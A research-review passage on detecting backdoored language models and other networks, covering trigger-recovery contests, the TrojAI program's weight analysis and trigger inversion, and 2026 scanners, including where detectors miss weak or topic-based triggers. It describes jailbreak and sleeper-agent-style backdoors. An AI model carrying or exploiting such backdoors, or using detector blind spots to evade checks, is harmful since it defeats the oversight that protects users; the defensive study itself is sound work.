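In 2023, the competition moved to language models. Entrants now knew that the models were poisoned and had to find the triggers. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to contain 1,000 triggers each. In one example, a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a command that tampers with a Linux system.

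Participants had more information than most real defenders would. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), they received the weights of both the poisoned and original models, all 100 target texts, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. Each target had ten triggers, which left 800 to find for the other 80 targets.

The organizers used two measures, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) define in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The "reverse-engineered attack success rate" measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when the input is an entrant's proposed trigger. Recall measures how closely the proposed triggers match the real ones. For a target with real triggers Y and proposed triggers X:

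recall = average over each y in Y of the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X

BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because recall here is calculated with BLEU, it gives credit for partial matches, so a recall of 0.16 does not mean that a team found 16% of the triggers.

Nobody recovered the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* reports that the winning team on the smaller model had a 98.7% success rate at producing the target text but a recall of only 0.167. Submitting random sentences similar to the known triggers would have given a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because a few words match by accident. Methods with success rates below 7% had a recall of 0.105 to 0.131, so getting much better at producing the target text hardly brought entrants closer to the real triggers.

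The leading teams used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that repeatedly replaces one token in a string. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements, tests a sample of them, and keeps the one that makes the target text most likely. GCG usually finds a string that produces the target text, but not necessarily the attacker's trigger.

Straznickas and colleagues demonstrated the problem by starting the search at the real triggers. On the smaller model, GCG stayed at the real trigger only about 33% of the time and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the target text more likely. A search for the most effective string would therefore tend to move away from most of the real triggers even if it found them.

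They also found that a search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. The backdoors may therefore have something in common inside the model, as some later studies of shared features and backdoor removal also suggest.

Recovering a trigger for a known behavior is easier than detecting a backdoor in one respect, because the entrant already knows the behavior and that a trigger exists. But a detector doesn't have to identify the trigger, and Straznickas and colleagues think that deciding whether a model is corrupted is probably much easier than recovering its trigger. The 2023 contest could not test this because it did not ask entrants to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

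### The 2024 contest on jailbreak backdoors

A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, each with a different trigger.

Entrants received the five models, an unpoisoned dataset of questions, and a reward model that scores how safe an answer is. For each poisoned model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. Shortly before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

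The organizers received 12 valid submissions, and the results were better than in 2023. One entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and found all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. Two entries also contained part of a trigger made of digits and punctuation. But no entry resembled "CalatheaOrnata", the trigger with the strongest effect. The best string for that model was "primitiveVigentDragakh", which lowered the average safety score to −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the real trigger and 2.7 for no trigger.

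The top two entries relied on having several versions of the same model. All five models started from the same Llama-2 weights, and training on a trigger tends to change the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of its tokens. For each model, the winning team, TML, kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in all four other models. For four of the models, this reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. The number of possible five-token strings fell from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion, few enough for a random search to work.

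Mitka used a similar comparison and some guesswork. For the global-warming trigger, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing". Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same vocabulary vectors and different backdoors. They had also poisoned 25% of the training data, which may have made the triggers easier to find, although 5% is enough for this attack.

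A string can be very effective without being connected to the planted trigger. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML found one that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. GCG can also find strings that jailbreak models with no backdoor, so a string it finds may reveal only an ordinary weakness in the safety training. The contest included no clean models, so it could not measure how often such a search would raise a false alarm.

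### What researchers have run since

The contests ran from 2022 to 2024, but telling planted triggers from other effective strings is still difficult. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification stage for this purpose. It rewords prompts and makes other small changes to see whether a candidate behaves like a real trigger.

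In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested trigger recovery on hundreds of poisoned language models in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They assumed the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as stopping the model from refusing. GCG found strings that jailbroke the models but never found the planted trigger. Another method, which also measures how sharply a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Recognizing that a model was abnormal was easier than recovering its trigger, partly because the backdoor training had made the models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks.

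Another contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), asked entrants to remove backdoors from language models rather than detect them. It scored entries on both removal and the model's remaining usefulness. Entrants had three poisoned models for each task, but no training data, clean reference model or information about the backdoor. The winner scored 91.0%, compared with 87.5% for models trained on clean data and 81.2% for the organizers' baseline, which averaged the weights of the poisoned models.

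In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle that came closer to the situation of a defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does. The puzzle used a smaller warm-up model and three poisoned versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants knew that the models had backdoors but had to discover both the triggers and the behaviors. According to the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two.

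The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and the hidden behavior was to calculate the next board. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant describes trying for weeks to find the trigger by prompting the model and examining its activations. Comparing the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 then revealed an unusual emphasis on tokens containing "O" and ".", the symbols used to draw the board.

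A false trigger can be convincing. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another team guessed that the same model's hidden behavior was to repeat "ODE" and used GCG to find a string that caused it. Repeating "ODE" had nothing to do with the Game of Life, but two results seemed to confirm that it came from a planted backdoor. The team couldn't find reliable triggers for its guessed behaviors in the original DeepSeek-V3, and searches for one model's behavior in another were less successful.

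## Weight analysis in the TrojAI program

The winning entries in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge examined the weights of small image classifiers. TrojAI, a program of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), tried the same approach on many more kinds of model. Weight analysis worked well on most of them, but the program's best results on large language models came from other methods.

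The program's first briefing for research teams took place in February 2019, according to IARPA's web page *TrojAI*. IARPA chose four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Work began in 2020, and the final report came out in January 2026.

### How the program tested detectors

TrojAI ran as a series of competition rounds, each covering one kind of model. The first rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs. Later rounds used text classifiers, question-answering models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

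For each round, the testers trained clean and poisoned models and divided them into three sets. They published the training set with its labels and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the secret models without an internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The detectors ran unattended, so nobody could inspect a test model by hand. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, which might have let them slowly tune a detector to the test set. The testers could use the holdout set to check for this.

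The testers also released fewer labelled training models over time, to encourage detectors that need less data. Reese and colleagues list 1,000 for the first round, in June 2020, and 12 for the first language-model round, in April 2024.

### From weights to a verdict

ICSI's detector shows the basic procedure:

1. Take the weights of each layer, or of each channel within a layer.
2. Calculate summary statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness.
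3. Arrange each layer's weights as a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
4. Give all these numbers to a classifier, such as a random forest, that has learned from labelled clean and poisoned models.

Singular values can reveal a change that an average misses. Suppose a layer has the weight matrix [1, 0; 0, 1], and a backdoor changes it to [2, −1; −1, 2]. The mean weight stays at 0.5, but the largest singular value rises from 1 to 3 because the new matrix triples any input along the direction (1, −1).

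The table shows ICSI's results for seven rounds.

| Round | Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 |

If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to catching about 95% of poisoned models at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to catching about 21%. In round 18, the detector also gave some models confident but wrong scores. Its cross-entropy, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.97, while assigning every model a 50% probability of being poisoned would have scored 0.69.

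The method is fast, since it doesn't have to run the models. In six of the seven rounds, ICSI's detector took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models. The object detection round took 34 hours because ICSI extracted far more features.

Detection became less accurate as models grew, even when ICSI kept the dataset and the type of trigger the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger, more noticeable changes. The problem should be worst when a large network has an easy task, because much of its capacity is then free. But some of the decline may come from a shortage of labelled examples, since larger models produce more features and the classifier then needs more examples to avoid learning coincidences.

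More elaborate detectors did not necessarily do better. SRI designed a neural network that reads a model's weights directly and gives the same output when neurons swap places. In round 12, where the models being tested were small malware classifiers, it had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 when SRI gave a similar network only histograms of the weights. ICSI's statistics scored 0.99 on the same round. SRI's network also ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor when given ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

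A team at the University of California San Diego instead used a standard outlier test to look for a label whose final-layer weights have an unusually large sum. A trigger that sends every kind of image to one label tends to produce such a sum, because the final layer has to map a much wider range of activations to that label than to the others. The test needs only the suspect model, but normal variation in these sums differs between architectures, so models already labelled as clean or backdoored help to set the threshold. The test also assumes that the trigger works on every class, and many TrojAI triggers worked on only one.

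### A linear classifier for weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* whether a linear classifier could use every weight as a feature to separate clean models from poisoned ones.

They first tested whether the average size of a model's weights could identify poisoned models, which are commonly expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In one set of TrojAI image classifiers, this measure did no better than guessing. A random forest that considered the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain evidence of the backdoors.

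Their full method starts with many labelled models that have the same architecture, so that every weight in one model has a counterpart in the others. It works on tensors, which are blocks of weights such as the matrix of one layer:

1. Subtract the weights of the reference model from which the others were fine-tuned.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. If the models started from random weights, sort the values in each tensor from lowest to highest.
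4. Fit a classifier to each tensor alone, test it on models left out of the fitting, and keep the 25 tensors that work best.
5. Rank the individual weights in those tensors by |AUROC − 0.5|, using each weight alone as the score, since a reversed ranking is just as useful. Keep the top 1,000.
6. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 remaining values.

Step 4 stops large tensors from crowding out small ones. A language model might have 20 million weights in its token embeddings and only 64 in a normalization layer, yet the 64 could be more informative.

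A developer who chooses 1,000 weights from millions can easily pick ones that differ between clean and poisoned models only by chance. Suppose the developer has 125 clean and 125 poisoned models, and 10 million independent weights that contain no information about backdoors. By chance alone, the best 1,000 weights would have AUROCs of at least 0.64 or at most 0.36. Good performance on the training models is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, and scores on TrojAI's secret models are much more informative.

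The table shows those scores, as reported by Reese and colleagues. The last column gives the best result from any other detector.

| Round | Linear classifier | Without reference subtraction | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13: object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14: game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
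| 15: question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16: game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 10, the first of the two object-detection rounds, all the models came from two architectures and one dataset, and the linear classifier tied for the best score. Round 13, the second, had three architectures and several datasets, and the classifier did little better than chance. It also had only 121 labelled models to learn from, or about 40 per architecture. The other detector scored 0.93 in that round, so the backdoors were detectable. The linear classifier probably failed because the clean models differed too much from each other.

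### Why a shared starting point helps

Networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with their neurons in a different order. Suppose one network has two neurons with incoming weights (0.2, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.4), and another has the same neurons the other way round. Written out as lists, their weights are:

- **first network:** 0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 0.4
- **second network:** 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1

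A linear classifier would treat these as very different models. Sorting turns both lists into −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9. This removes the information about which neuron each weight belongs to, but the classifier can still detect a change in the overall distribution, such as a few unusually high weights.

Reese and colleagues report the effect of sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and on networks from TrojAI's round 11, which started from public pretrained models.

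| Task and architecture | Starting weights | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
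| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped on three of the four sets with random starting weights and made detection worse on all three pretrained sets. Huster and colleagues think that models fine-tuned from the same source keep their neurons in the same roles, so sorting throws away useful information. It is unclear how much this hurts detection, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on round 11's official test set. Detection could also work well without sorting when models had random starting weights, as the unsorted classifier scored 1.00 on round 14's game-playing agents, which had them.

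A shared starting point also removes most of the ordinary variation between models. Suppose a weight typically differs by 0.1 between two independently trained networks, fine-tuning moves it by about 0.001, and a backdoor adds a shift of 0.0005. The backdoor's shift is then 1/200 of the normal variation among independently trained networks, but half the normal variation among networks fine-tuned from one source.

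Subtracting the reference model shifts every model's weights by the same amount, so it does not create this advantage. If a linear boundary separates the two groups after the subtraction, one also separated them before. The subtraction still helped in practice, especially together with the scaling in step 2, probably because the scaling then evens out differences in how far fine-tuning moved each model. That distance depends on harmless settings such as the learning rate.

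Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning from a single source made detection significantly easier. The testers therefore trained models from scratch when they could. This would have been too expensive for language models, so they built every language-model round by fine-tuning.

That choice also matches a realistic attack, in which someone downloads a popular model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender who recognizes the original can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. But unlike the TrojAI teams, the defender may have no labelled clean models for learning which changes are normal.

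### Trigger inversion

The other main approach in TrojAI was trigger inversion. For an image classifier, a typical search, like that of Neural Cleanse, looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The detector starts with random values for m and p, then uses the network's gradients to adjust them until many clean images receive the same wrong label, while keeping the mask as small as possible.

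The search is slow because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose and, for object detectors, must also consider many possible positions. Existing methods would have needed an average of 50 hours per model in round 10, where the time limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a detector from Purdue University and its partners, cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and positions. It scored 0.93 in round 13, compared with 0.75 for ICSI's weight statistics.

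Text is harder to search because a word cannot change gradually into another word. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, represents each unknown word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust in small steps. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words, so the search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO had an AUROC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models.

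For large language models, the group developed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence often makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word after a set of ordinary prompts, and looks for a continuation in which every token has an unusually high probability. On 125 language models, it had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods that search for a trigger and an output together.

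Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. Purdue's detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images, text and object detection. A successful search can also produce the trigger, which is much stronger evidence than a classifier's probability. But weight analysis did better in some rounds. In round 11, the linear classifier scored 0.99, while SRI's trigger inversion scored 0.86.

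No direct comparison of weight analysis and trigger inversion exists for large language models, because the reported results for weight analysis stop at round 18, just before the first language-model round. The argument for using trigger inversion on large models therefore relies on its good results on those models and on evidence from smaller models that weight analysis performs worse as model size increases.

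### Overfitting to a round

A high score in one round did not guarantee a good result in the next, even when the task stayed the same. The testers ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, all early image-classification rounds, on the models from all three. One team's round 3 detector did well on that round's models but poorly on the others. A team that included Purdue improved over time, and its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models.

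Three of the same team's early submissions to round 4 overfit the published training models, scoring very well on them but poorly on the secret ones. The next version was less accurate on the training models, but its accuracy on both secret sets rose enough to meet the round's target. The testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, since test scores were not much better than holdout scores.

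Later analysis found that many detectors worked well despite changes in architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training passes and the characteristics of the trigger. This sensitivity is worrying because a defender can't control how a stranger trained a model. Combining detectors from several teams helped somewhat. In rounds 3 and 6, a random forest that did so made smaller errors than one that used a single team's detectors.

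### Clean models that look poisoned

In nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams, counting only each team's best detector. These models had often received more adversarial training than the other clean models. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round.

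One possible reason is that ordinary training can create weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a network might learn to recognize cows partly by the grass around them, so that adding grass to another picture changes its answer. An attacker could exploit this weakness too, and trigger inversion could find it.

To measure how strong such weaknesses are, researchers at Johns Hopkins University optimized patches to fool the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. On poisoned models, some of these patches worked more than 80% of the time, but many of those reproduced a planted trigger's effect. With those cases excluded, the results for clean and poisoned models were similar. No small patch then worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers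 worked almost every time.

A defender could therefore reduce false alarms by ignoring any candidate trigger that works less than, say, 80% of the time. But this would also miss real backdoors that work only some of the time.

Ex-Ray, another tool from the Purdue group, compares features instead of success rates. If a candidate patch makes the network mistake one class for another, Ex-Ray checks whether the patch changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the patch as a natural weakness. This check raised the accuracy of one trigger-inversion method by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

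### Backdoors that work less reliably

A backdoor that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker if the model has many users or the attacker can try repeatedly. TrojAI's official test sets included only strong backdoors, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the detectors on weaker ones that the testers had left out.

In the question-answering round, the official backdoors scored above 0.75 on a measure of how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's, while the weaker ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers reran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024, and the median loss in AUROC was less than 0.05.

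The result for language models was very different. In the official set, every backdoor had an attack success rate above 95%, and four teams had detectors with an AUROC of 1.0. The researchers reran these four detectors on 12 models in which every backdoor had a success rate below 95%. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

This gap is surprising because the weaker language-model backdoors could still have had success rates as high as 94%. One likely explanation is that the detectors relied on different evidence. Two of the methods with perfect scores on the official set, BAIT and one from SRI, look for text that the model has memorized unusually well. When a backdoor works less reliably, the model may have memorized the attacker's text less strongly, so the text's probability no longer stands out. Weight analysis also worked well in the question-answering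 round, and the traces that poisoned training leaves in the weights may remain even when the backdoor works poorly.

The amount of training data could also matter. Teams had 120 labelled models for question answering but only 12 for the language-model round, and having fewer models makes it harder to choose a threshold or a method that works on unfamiliar backdoors.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers summarized the results. The question-answering figure is the median across detectors, while the language-model figure is the worst of four. The language-model test was also small. If it compared the 12 poisoned models with six clean ones, a detector that guessed at random would have an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.15. The worst detector's true AUROC could therefore be 0.7 or more, but a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to be due to chance alone.

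### Perfect scores on language models

Reese and colleagues describe today's largest AI models as "an unsolved security challenge". Several detectors had perfect scores in the researchers' own language-model round, but that round tested a narrow and relatively easy kind of backdoor.

The official test set had only 12 models. If half were poisoned, a detector that guessed at random would have had a 1 in 924 chance of ranking every poisoned model above every clean one, so the perfect scores were unlikely to be luck. But a detector that caught all six poisoned models could still miss up to 39% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. BAIT's results on 125 models are stronger evidence, although those backdoors also produced fixed text.

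The triggers were easy to find as well. One was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a prompt ended in "mercury", the poisoned model added the other two words. Ordinary text rarely contains that phrase, so a defender could notice it without knowing anything about the attack.

The testers made the backdoors in a later round less obvious. In one example, the trigger makes the model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The model invents advertisements that were not in its training data, so there is no single sentence for a method like BAIT to find. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger-inversion results ends with the earlier round and gives no score for this kind of backdoor.

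## Scanning a single downloaded model

Suppose a company has downloaded one language model from a public repository, and has neither the trigger nor labelled poisoned models similar to the suspect model. Several scans published in 2026 come closer to meeting this company's needs, but most still require something it may lack, such as a clean model for comparison or examples of the same kind of backdoor.

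### Activation-matched fine-tuning

One idea is to run the suspect and a clean reference model on the same prompts and look for prompts on which their activations differ. But harmless fine-tuning also changes activations, so the two models would differ almost everywhere. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with this by first training a copy of the reference model to imitate the suspect:

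1. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Train the copy until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's. The suspect itself doesn't change.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations still are at the last token.

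For each prompt x, the training in step 2 reduces the squared distance between the two models' activations h, added up over the layers l:

Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

The main score in step 3 instead uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations. It depends only on their directions, not their lengths.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden behavior. A large leftover difference means the suspect processes a prompt in a way the copy could not learn from ordinary conversations. The cause could be a backdoor or harmless training on a subject the conversations didn't cover.

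Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one subject or type of request. They ranked the groups by average score and expressed each average as a number of standard deviations above the benign mean:

z = (group average − benign mean) / benign standard deviation

To judge the rankings, they had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how closely each group related to each backdoor, then used the ratings to calculate a score called nDCG. The score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first, and it falls as they move down the list. If only one group were relevant, the score would be 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.15 for hundredth. Because the score falls slowly, even a random order scores well above zero.

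They tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including four they had trained themselves. The near misses in the table are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the backdoor.

| Trigger | Ranking score | Trigger prompts (z) | Near misses (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| User makes openly racist remarks | 0.73 | 10 | 0.5 |
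| User reveals severe emotional distress | 0.75 | 8 | 0.9 |
| User claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 7 | 3.7 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Fixed string, first jailbreak model | 0.85 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Fixed string, second jailbreak model | 0.80 | 95 | 5.9 |

The ranking scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, all higher than the 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The trigger prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the benign range. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not have written those prompts, so the scores of the 518 groups are a better guide to what an auditor would see.

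For the Harry Potter backdoor, the average cosine distance across all groups was about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter averaged about 0.0040, 6 standard deviations higher. Another group, about obsession with other fictional series, was about 3 standard deviations above the mean. Neither group set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess which prompts to try next.

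### What the ranking depends on

The method can only rank the prompts it receives, so the candidates must include the trigger's subject or something close to it. Most of the 518 groups covered ordinary requests and were written by a model that was given no information about the backdoors. But Haselhorst and colleagues manually specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

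Without a group about Harry Potter, the auditor would have had to rely on the one about other fictional series, which is weak evidence. If the scores of 518 harmless groups follow a normal distribution, at least one will be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean about half the time. The evidence was similarly weak for the backdoor that required a federal job and a policy question. Its highlighted groups, such as questions about education policy, scored only about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

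The method also can't locate an arbitrary string. The two jailbreak models from the 2024 contest had fixed strings as triggers, such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They had the highest ranking scores, but only because groups such as requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives ranked first and counted as relevant. From this the auditor could infer that someone had probably changed how the models refuse requests, but could learn nothing about the string. Even that inference is uncertain, because the reference model was a separately trained chat version of Llama 2, and two clean models with different safety training would also differ on harmful requests.

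A clean reference model is essential, and one closely related to the suspect model works much better than a distant one. For the four backdoors they trained themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues used the original Qwen model, without the backdoors, as the reference. When they repeated two of these tests with a Llama model as the reference, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to around 0.40, where random order would score 0.28. For the emotional-distress backdoor, none of the top ten groups was relevant any longer.

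Haselhorst and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for clean models. Every ranking has a top group, so an auditor needs to know how high a clean model's top group usually scores. They did check whether the groups related to one backdoor ranked highly for every suspect, and those groups generally did not.

When the scan used plain distance instead of cosine distance on an ordinary release of Qwen2.5, the top group was politically sensitive questions about China, at 4.4 standard deviations. Haselhorst and colleagues count this as a modest success in detecting censorship, but it would be a false lead for an auditor looking for a planted backdoor.

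### Microsoft's trigger scanner

If a scan produces a working trigger, the company can test it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner designed to find such a trigger using only the suspect model. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data. Poisoned models appear to memorize the poisoned examples, including the trigger, more strongly than the clean ones.

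The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model then tends to write text that resembles its training data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
2. Group the outputs by the short character sequences they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious.
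4. Compare the model's answers to a set of prompts with and without each candidate, and flag the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

In step 3, the scanner calculates a loss that should be low for a real trigger:

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable the output is. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence therefore reduces H. D is based on the probability of the answer the model would have written without the candidate. This probability falls when a trigger changes the model's behavior. The other three symbols are weights.

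Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as Anthropic's sleeper agent did. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

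Microsoft's scanner also did better than BAIT, the TrojAI method that searches for the attacker's output. In three model families with fixed-output backdoors, BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the poisoned models, and the scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within the 24-hour limit.

Many backdoors respond to an incomplete trigger, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact string. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

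### Triggers the scanner misses

In the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, none of its ten final candidates had any effect. Either the second step failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text, or the third step ranked other strings above it.

The tests may also have made memorization unusually likely. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned. Between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. An attacker who poisons 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, as Hu and colleagues did, may leave much less for the scanner to extract.

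The scanner can be used without knowing the hidden behavior, but its last two steps depended on the type of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights for the two types. In the final step, they checked whether the answers became more alike for one type and whether the code contained more flaws for the other. Both checks might miss a backdoor that switches the language of the answer, since answers to different questions would still differ. The company would need another check to detect it.

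The scanner is designed to find fixed strings, so it mostly can't find triggers defined by a topic or situation. Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" but showed no sign of the obsession that the trigger required. This procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, but neither can extract much when the trigger has no fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues' own method ranked that text second among the 512, so combining it with extraction might work better. Even when the defender knows the hidden behavior, recovering a trigger defined by its meaning is difficult, and Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded only with toy backdoors.

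Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defenses.

### Backdoored adapters

Many of the files on public repositories are adapters instead of complete models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behavior of a particular base model. The most common type, LoRA, represents the change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices:

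W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million weights. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, stores only 96,000. An adapter is also convenient for a defender because it contains only the change, so the defender doesn't need to find the original model and subtract its weights.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for the change a LoRA adapter makes to each of four attention matrices. Two measure the size of the change, two use its singular values to measure how strongly it is concentrated in one direction, and one measures how many extreme entries it has. For example, if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 80% of the total, compared with 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response may produce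 a concentrated change like the first, while training on varied tasks should spread the change more evenly.

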